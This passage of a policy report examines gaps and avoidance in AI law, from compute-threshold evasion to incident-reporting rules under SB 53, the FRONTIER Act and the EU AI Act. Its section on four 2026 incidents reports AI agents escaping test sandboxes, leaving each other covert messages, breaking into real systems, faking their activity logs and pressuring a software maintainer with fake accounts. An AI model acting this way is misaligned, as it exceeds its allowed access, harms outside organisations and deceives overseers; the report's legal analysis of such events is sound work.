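ln(*W*/*A*) = constant + *σ* ln(*p<sub>A</sub>*/*p<sub>W</sub>*)

*σ* measures how easily a firm can swap one for the other. If *σ* is zero, the ratio stays fixed whatever the rules cost. If it is one, doubling the relative price of air pollution doubles the ratio. This reasoning does not depend on matter being conserved, so an AI company may also change what it does when a law makes one course of action more expensive than a close substitute. Such changes are most likely to be found where legal duties begin, such as at the release of a model, a computing threshold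 or a listed use.

### Longer use before release

A law that applies only once a company releases a model gives the company a reason to keep it internal for longer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this weakness to product law, which assumes that risks arise once a product reaches the market. But a company can also affect outsiders by using an unreleased model internally, for example to analyse its customers' private data or to make a feed harder to stop using.

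Companies use models internally before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to writing the reports that the new laws require, says the most advanced models are usually used internally for weeks or months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also appear to have had a period of internal use.

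Some researchers expect more of this. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20 per cent expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would keep their best model to themselves and sell cheaper models trained from it, because releasing the best model would be uneconomic and help rivals copy it.

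None of this shows that regulation has lengthened internal use. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act and before any American frontier law. It spent the six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development. The participant's reasons were commercial. A longer delay might also be good, if the company used the time to find faults that would otherwise have reached customers.

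To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the dates of each model's first internal use and its release, for several years before and after a law took effect, along with the same dates from developers the law does not cover. If the gap between the two dates grew only for the regulated companies, and they did no more testing than before, avoidance would be the likely explanation. California's SB 53 leaves less room for this avoidance because its duties extend to internal use. The summaries that developers send to the state could supply some of the dates, if the summaries included them and the state published them. The same data would be worth collecting in Europe because the EU AI Act exempts research before release.

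### Staying below a computing threshold

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares laws that use computing thresholds and finds that they all count the computing used to train a model but not the computing it uses when it answers. A developer could therefore stay just below the threshold in training and make up the difference by using more computing when the model answers. *Beyond Training* credits Pistillo and Villalobos with identifying this and three other ways around the thresholds: fine-tuning a smaller model (giving it further, specialised training), reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

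*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training. Suppose a model took 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, half the EU threshold for presumed systemic risk. Fine-tuning it with another 1 per cent would bring the total to 5.05 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still far below the threshold, even if the model became much better at a dangerous task.

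These arguments describe what developers could do, but they don't document anyone doing it to escape a law. The methods also save money, so companies would use them even without a threshold. Economists' standard test for this kind of avoidance is to check whether unusually many people report incomes just below the level at which a tax starts. A researcher could similarly check whether training runs bunch just below 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations after a law takes effect but not before. That would require reliable figures for each model's training, including unreleased models, and many developers keep those figures private.

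### Relabelled uses

Laws that cover only listed uses give companies a reason to describe or design their products differently. In Wang and colleagues' example, seed producers did this to avoid Europe's rules on altered crops. California's SB 243 gives AI companies a similar opportunity because it does not cover bots used only for research. A company might market a companion bot as a research assistant without changing how it talks to users.

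Redesigning a product can also remove the harm. SB 243 excludes video game characters only if they cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm, so a developer who actually met that condition would have done much of what the legislature wanted. Relabelling a product counts as displacement only when the behaviour that worried the legislature continues under the new name.

For companion chatbots, this prediction is based on the wording of the statute, not on how companies have responded. A fair test would compare the descriptions of a large sample of apps before and after the law took effect, and have testers hold the same conversations with each app at both dates. If many apps were no longer described as companions but lonely users still became attached to them, the law would have changed little beyond the descriptions.

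### Other models and other countries

Users, like companies, can shift harm from one outlet to another. If a developer closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can try a rival service, one based abroad, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The model's developer cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded.

How much harm shifts to other models probably depends on the task. Many models can write a false invoice, so blocking the request on one of them may achieve little. If only the two or three most capable models can help with a particular cyberattack, safeguards on all of them leave the attacker with no equal substitute until other developers catch up. So controls on the leading developers should prevent a larger share of the rarest and most technical harms than of everyday fraud. This prediction is based on people's incentives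 and doesn't include an estimate of how many would switch models.

Measuring what share of people refused by one developer's model succeed elsewhere would take data from more than one company, because a developer can count the requests it refuses but cannot see what those people do next. Investigators would need to record which model an offender used, when this can be established, and compare total losses from a type of fraud before and after a large provider tightened its rules. If that provider's share of cases fell while total losses stayed the same, most of the harm had probably moved elsewhere. Comparing countries where the provider changed its rules at different times would help rule out other causes.

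The three positions deal with different kinds of movement. An integrated permit could stop a plant from shifting pollution from its chimney to its river, but it would not have prevented the 11 per cent rise at the same firm's other plants. Duties on the whole company might have done so. In AI, rules that covered a developer's internal use, releases and products would remove most of the incentive to move activity between them. Using spending to decide which developers are covered would reduce the incentive to keep one model below a computing threshold. Neither measure would affect a fraudster who switched to a foreign company's model. Ordinary fraud law would still apply to him, but enforcing it would depend on the police finding him.

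## Do current AI laws leave gaps?

A law can miss a harm even when nobody is trying to evade the law, because lawmakers wrote no rule for that harm or wrote one that applies only after someone is hurt. Evidence on how often this happens includes researchers' counts of which risks and industries AI laws and policies mention, and a series of incidents in 2026 that tested the laws when AI agents broke into real computer systems.

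### Counting federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 American federal documents on AI with the judgments of 272 experts. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include statutes, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on how well it covered 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. The lowest score meant no mention, the middle score a brief mention, and the top score a clear description of specific measures. The researchers chose this model after comparing several with human reviewers on only six documents, a small test for a model that would score 684.

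In late 2025 the experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5, over three anonymous rounds. Hung and colleagues then calculated a mismatch for each pair of sector and risk:

mismatch = (*v* − 1)/4 − *s*

Here *v* is the experts' rating, and *s* is the share of federal documents about the risk that also mention the sector. Suppose experts rate health care at 4 for privacy breaches, which makes *v* 0.75, and 30 per cent of the documents on privacy mention health care. The mismatch is 0.75 − 0.30, or 0.45. It would be zero only if three quarters of those documents mentioned health care, which nobody would expect. Most scores are therefore positive, and only the ranking of sectors is informative.

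The researchers calculated one score per sector by squaring its mismatches for all 24 risks, averaging them and taking the square root, which gives extra weight to large mismatches. With only two risks, a sector with mismatches of 0.4 and 0.4 would score 0.4, while one with 0.7 and 0.1 would score 0.5. A second version of the score also accounts for how extensively the documents discuss each sector. If half the documents on a risk mention a sector, but always briefly, the sector's coverage for that risk falls from 0.5 to about 0.22.

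Public administration, national security, information and scientific services received the most attention. Finance, insurance, health care and social assistance received less, although the experts considered them highly vulnerable. The risks the documents covered most often were security, robustness and failures of governance. They seldom discussed environmental harm, the devaluation of human work or dangers from interactions between AI agents. For nearly every risk, fewer than half the documents that mentioned it described measures in any detail.

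A low count of AI documents does not prove that the law has a gap. The database behind the study usually leaves out general laws, so it would miss the law requiring lenders to explain why they refused credit. Banks and hospitals may attract few AI documents because older laws already regulate them closely, as defenders of existing law would expect. The study also counts bills that died in committee as well as enacted statutes. Hung and colleagues say they measure attention in documents, not whether regulation is adequate. Their ranking is useful as a list of places to check for gaps.

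### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions where no company trains frontier models. They searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and proposals for prohibitions and for provisions on model evaluation, serious-incident reporting and duties to assess systemic risks. They recorded each relevant provision separately and noted where they found none.

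Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. Just five have more than one provision in each area. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Most of these governments rely on regulators they already had. Four in five of these bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI, and incident reports go through channels built for other purposes. For example, if a bank's AI assistant leaked customers' details, the bank might have to tell the banking regulator, while the company that trained the model might have no matching duty. Prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so officials usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they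 can act.

Some of this may be sensible. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's view that governments without a frontier developer can do little to constrain American companies and should concentrate on how people use the models. But that approach depends on somebody else regulating the developers.

These counts are imperfect because they treat a sentence in a national strategy and a duty that the EU can enforce with large fines as one provision each. Guidance may also work without legal force if companies want government contracts. The finding about evaluation is stronger evidence because it concerns whether a duty exists. If a developer released a poorly tested model, nineteen of the twenty jurisdictions could not show that the developer had broken a binding rule on evaluation.

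### Four incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had relaxed the usual safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. Agents running on the models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found this message board and 700 joined the attack.

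OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them mainly to a misunderstanding with a contractor. The models were told to break into a fictional target and were told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. A newer model stopped when it came to the same conclusion.

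In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the portal's data as non-sensitive figures, such as spending data. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent was not believed to have reached personal information.

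The fourth incident happened in July, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned acts against real systems or people across ten runs. The institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

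All four cases involve AI agents acting against computer systems or the people who run them, so they provide no evidence about gaps in laws on lending, medical advice or companion chatbots. They are not isolated, however. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed a similar incident involving three companies in September, and Mission Local reports another at Meta.

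### The duty to report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

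- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changing or copying them out, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

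None of the four incidents is known to have injured anyone, so only the last category could apply. An earlier version of the bill was wider, but the committee records that legislators limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", among other changes to satisfy opponents. They therefore knew that a developer might lose control of a model without hurting anyone, and chose to leave such cases out.

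In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the Hugging Face breach against the deception category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The breach probably met the condition about testing, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Deception was less clear, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial damage and fell far short of killing 50 people.

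At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The best evidence of deception came out about two weeks later, when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported after an investigation that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI but does not settle the point about catastrophic risk. A company or official deciding whether an incident is reportable may therefore need facts that only a thorough investigation can supply.

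The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, uses the same four categories but does not require death or injury for loss of control or interference with a model's weights. Under the U.S. House text, a developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. A violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count separately. The bill does not define "loss of control". The term would seem to cover agents that escaped a closed test and attacked a company, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that roughly followed its instructions but acted against the wrong target.

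The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A small intrusion might therefore not qualify, even if the Act covers the model.

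The table applies these tests to the four incidents. The FRONTIER Act entries assume that the bill was law at the time and that each model was large enough to be covered.

| Incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | Computer-crime, privacy or civil law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state; arguable under the deception category | Probably reportable as loss of control | Disputed, because OpenAI never released the main model | Civil suit under California's computer-crime statute; privacy law if the agents reached personal data |
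| Anthropic models and three organisations | Not reportable: no known injury, and no sign that the models deceived Anthropic | Uncertain: the models pursued their assigned task but attacked real systems | Disputed; the answer may differ among the three models | Computer-crime law might apply, but knowledge would be hard to prove; privacy law if the data described people |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Apparently not reportable: no known injury or deception of OpenAI | Probably reportable if the agent went beyond its instructions | Doubtful: no serious harm is known, and the portal is outside the EU | Computer-crime law might apply; privacy law probably not, as there is no evidence of access to personal data |
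| UK AI Security Institute's test | Not reportable: no known injury, and the deception was aimed at outsiders | Uncertain: a government tester, not the developer, was running the model | Doubtful: a British government test with no known serious harm | Computer-crime law might apply, but intent would be hard to prove and there was little damage to compensate |

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way as California, but their laws are not yet in force.

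Adding more harms to SB 53 would not have changed the first column, since the law's list already includes unsupervised cyberattacks. The breaches did too little damage to trigger the reporting duty. A single regime for all AI harms would also have missed them if it had required reports only after an injury.

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

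### Hacking, privacy and civil claims

A breach that no AI law requires a company to report may still be unlawful. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. The group argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

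Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the legal theory behind the lawsuit. California's computer-crime statute applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer system or causes someone else to. Since January 2026, another California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

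The law on autonomy removes one possible defence, but the group must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI can say it tried to keep its agents off the internet. The group can respond that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The court would have to decide whether knowing about earlier escapes amounts to knowingly causing this one. Anthropic would have a stronger answer to a similar claim, because it believed its test environment had no internet connection.

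In November, California sued OpenAI over the same breach, although the state's own emergency office did not consider it reportable. OpenAI objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

Privacy law provides another route to disclosure. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the British and European duties to report a personal data breach apply equally when no human carried out the attack. But these duties fall mainly on the organisation that held the data, so Hugging Face would have to report rather than OpenAI. They also depend on the victim noticing the intrusion, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had done so before Anthropic contacted them.

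These cases partly support defenders of existing law, because a court can award damages without deciding what counts as a catastrophic risk. But a lawsuit can begin only after someone learns of the breach, and existing law did not clearly require OpenAI to tell the public.

### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after all four incidents had happened. It can now demand information, order companies to restrict or recall a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

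The Commission began by requesting information. Soares reports that by 21 September it had asked providers how they protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin that enforcement had begun. Euronews reported the same day that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Euronews report.

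Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. MLex (2026), a legal news service, explains that the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act does not address cases where a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

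The narrow reading of the Act starts from its design as product law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Küsters likewise says in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the think tank CEP, that the Act exempts testing before release and that the duty to report serious incidents relates to market access. OpenAI never released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so on this reading it had no duty to report what that model did. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that would not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape is unplanned.

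The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Its argument is strongest for a model that later goes on sale, because a company could hardly manage that model's risks properly if it ignored everything that happened before release. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs, but wants the AI Office to have more staff and political support.

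The wider reading is harder to defend for a model that never reaches the market, since the exemption seems written for that case. But agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an internal research model. This may help the Commission, because if either company was already selling one of those models in Europe, it would be harder for that company to invoke the exemption for what that model did.

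The Commission could also focus on the company's precautions instead of the breach. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to argue about whether an escape is a real-world test, but it would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applies to research.

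Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. If the Commission fines either company and that company appeals, the EU's courts may have to decide between the two readings, and until then it will remain unclear whether the Act has a gap here.

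### Gaps, late discovery and weak enforcement

SB 53 has a clear gap because it leaves out any loss of control that injures nobody, apart from the narrow category of deception. A better-staffed regulator could not close this gap without new legislation. Most of the other failures in these cases had different causes, and a wider definition alone would not fix them.

One cause was slow discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May did not make its significance clear to the people who handled a related security incident in July. After an alert on 19 July, the company moved quickly, connecting its agents to the breach the next day and going public the day after. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident, then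 notified the organisations within days. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery and the FRONTIER Act's from a reasonable belief, so neither law would have required a report from either company before it knew it had a problem. Under both, a developer that seldom checks its records would rarely have anything to report.

The Medicare breach happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell the victim, the Australian government, until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised the company's response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that reveal further delays and worries in Canberra. A stricter reporting law in California or Europe might not have helped, because companies send those reports to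 officials in Sacramento or Brussels, and the Australian government would have depended on those officials to pass the news on.

Weak enforcement is easiest to see in another European case. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. Soares reports that, according to the Commission, the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, and OpenAI did not. The Commission can be right only if the Act covers at least some incidents during testing, which is the point in dispute.

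OpenAI has since filed a report on a different incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI may have filed it out of caution, without accepting the Commission's reading, and the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover.

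California has a similar problem. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state also relied on OpenAI for most of what it knew. The company let METR and Redwood Research investigate only an 18-day period ending on 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded to the breach. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to disclose much of this, because even a mandatory report has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

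## Can lists of harms be updated fast enough?

Governor Newsom's office defended SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach by saying that the state can update the law as threats change. Every harm-specific law depends on a similar promise, because its drafters know their list of harms is incomplete. Half a century of American pollution law provides evidence of how long such updates take.

### Eight hazardous air pollutants in twenty years

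The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited a few common pollutants and created a separate programme for hazardous ones, which can cause cancer and other serious illnesses. Congress left it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list these pollutants and set a standard for each. By 1990 the agency had listed eight: beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides, arsenic and coke oven emissions. It had finished standards for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026).

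*Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (Garrett and Winner, 1992) gives several reasons for the slow pace. The Act required standards that protected health with "an ample margin of safety". The EPA had found no safe dose for carcinogens, so some environmental groups argued that the law required zero emissions, which would have closed major industries. Listing a pollutant could therefore commit the agency to much more than it wanted to do. A court eventually rejected the zero-emissions reading, but it also held that the agency had to decide what level was safe without considering cost. Many of the standards the agency did issue spent years in litigation.

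Many people also thought that these pollutants harmed mainly factory workers, whom workplace safety law already protected. That view became harder to hold in 1989, when the first Toxics Release Inventory showed how large the emissions were. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* cites industry reports of 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants emitted in 1987.

In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the Act. At its earlier pace, the agency would have needed more than 470 years to list that many. Congress also made listing less drastic by tying the first round of standards to what well-run plants already achieved. Existing plants in a large category had to do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12 per cent. The agency had two years to regulate the first 40 categories of plant and ten years to finish. It has now issued standards for more than 230 categories.

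The list itself has hardly changed since. The Congressional Research Service counts four removals and one addition, a solvent called 1-bromopropane, in 2022. A slower rate was to be expected, because a list of 189 left fewer obvious candidates than a list of eight. The eleven-year wait for 1-bromopropane is harder to excuse. Anyone may petition for an addition, and the agency is supposed to answer within 18 months, but a solvent makers' association and New York State had asked for this one in 2010 and 2011.

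### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical. It let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without a review. The agency could restrict one of these only if it showed an unreasonable risk and chose the least burdensome remedy. In 1989 it used this power to ban most uses of asbestos, and two years later a court overturned most of the ban. Congress waited until 2016 to require the agency to work through the existing chemicals and evaluate their risks. In 2024 the agency banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

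The exempted chemicals included some of the PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting substances used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Companies had made PFAS since the 1940s. In May 2000 the manufacturer 3M announced that it would phase out PFOS, one of the main PFAS, which scientists had by then found in the blood of people across the country. New Jersey adopted the first state drinking-water limit for a PFAS in 2018. The EPA set the first national limits in April 2024, covering six PFAS. A year later it announced plans to withdraw four of those limits and give water companies until 2031 to meet the other two.

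During the wait, manufacturers replaced some PFAS with others. DuPont replaced one of them with GenX, which was later among the six PFAS that the EPA limited. When a law lists chemicals by name, regulators have to add each substitute separately.

### Deepfake sexual images

Fake sexual images of real people have the longest legal history of any AI harm. They became widespread in December 2017, after a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in and others copied the method. Virginia extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to cover fakes from July 2019, and California gave victims a right to sue from January 2020. By October 2026, 48 of the 50 states had laws on the subject, according to *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an article by the face-recognition company CaraComp.

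Congress took much longer. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, almost seven and a half years after the first wave. The Act immediately made it a crime to publish such images without consent, but gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by 20 May 2026, a day after the duty began. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC invites victims to report any platform that misses the deadline.

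A new version of the harm appeared during that extra year. According to the technology news blog Techdirt, in late 2025 and early 2026 people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make images of others, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down. The removal duty was not yet in force, and it would not have applied to many of the images anyway, because the Act covers nudity and sexual conduct but not swimwear.

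### The European timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. Their additions included a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's official timeline, *AI Act* (2025). That chapter became enforceable in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

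The list of high-risk uses dates from the first draft, yet companies still do not have to comply with most of the duties attached to it. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in June the Parliament and the member states approved amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that moved the date for most listed uses to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI built into products such as toys and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Omnibus did not change the date for enforcing the model chapter. That chapter, which legislators added late, is therefore enforceable well before the original list.

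Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish to have technical standards and guidelines ready before the duties began. A rule requiring a company to manage the risks of its hiring software is hard to follow until someone has worked out what adequate testing involves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU merely postponed the duties instead of fixing this.

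The delay also enlarges an exemption much like the American one of 1976. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt from them unless someone significantly changes the design. Companies now have another sixteen months to launch exempt products.

### Who may change the European lists

The EU did foresee that its list of high-risk uses would age, and it let the Commission amend the list without a new statute. The Commission must review the list every year. It may add a use that meets two conditions:

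- the use falls within one of eight areas already in the Act, namely biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes;
- the use poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already listed.

The Parliament or the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

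Suppose schools begin using software that predicts which pupils will drop out, and the predictions lead teachers to give up on some of them. If the existing entries on education did not cover this use, the Commission could add it. A companion chatbot that drains a lonely adult's savings would be harder to add, because companionship is not one of the eight areas. Adding a ninth area, or banning a use outright, requires full legislation.

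Even full legislation can pass quickly if a suitable bill is already under consideration. The Omnibus was before the Parliament and the member states when the Grok images spread, and they used it to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That was about eleven months after the images became a scandal. Without the Omnibus, the Commission would have had to draft a new bill.

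### Thresholds that officials may only raise

American officials would have less power to keep the FRONTIER Act current. Its rulemaking section doesn't let them add a fourth route to the definition of catastrophic risk, so only Congress could add a newly discovered danger outside the existing three. They could change which developers the Act covers, but only to cover fewer. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to "increase" the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, and the revenue and spending thresholds for the heavier duties, but not to lower any of them.

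The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithms and hardware when doing so. Better algorithms usually let a developer reach a given ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose that training a model to give expert help with a dangerous virus takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, and that new methods halve that figure every year. In two years a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a quarter of the threshold. The Under Secretary could publish a finding that such models are dangerous but could not bring them under the Act.

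A one-way power has some advantages. It stops an official from extending the law to small companies without a vote in Congress. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will gradually catch more ordinary models, and officials need a way to exempt them. These are reasons to make the threshold easy to raise, but they don't justify making it impossible to lower, since Congress could have allowed that subject to a longer notice period or a right of veto.

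The EU AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can make the changes.

### Legal lags and the growth of AI capabilities

The table lists the dates. The lags are not strictly comparable, because some run from the first widespread harm or use and others from a statute or proposal.

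| Subject | Starting point | Legal response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous air pollutants | Clean Air Act, December 1970 | Congress's list of 189, November 1990 | Almost 20 years |
| Chemicals exempted in 1976 | Toxic Substances Control Act, October 1976 | Duty to evaluate existing chemicals, June 2016 | Almost 40 years |
| PFAS | 3M's announcement, May 2000 | National drinking-water limits, April 2024 | Almost 24 years |
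| Deepfake sexual images | First wave, December 2017 | Virginia's law, July 2019 | 1 year 7 months |
| Deepfake sexual images | First wave, December 2017 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
| Deepfake sexual images | First wave, December 2017 | Federal removal duty, May 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
| General-purpose models in the EU | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Power to enforce the model chapter, August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
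| High-risk uses in the EU | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties for most listed uses, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Grok's undressing images in the EU | Turn of 2026 | Ban on such systems, December 2026 | About 11 months |

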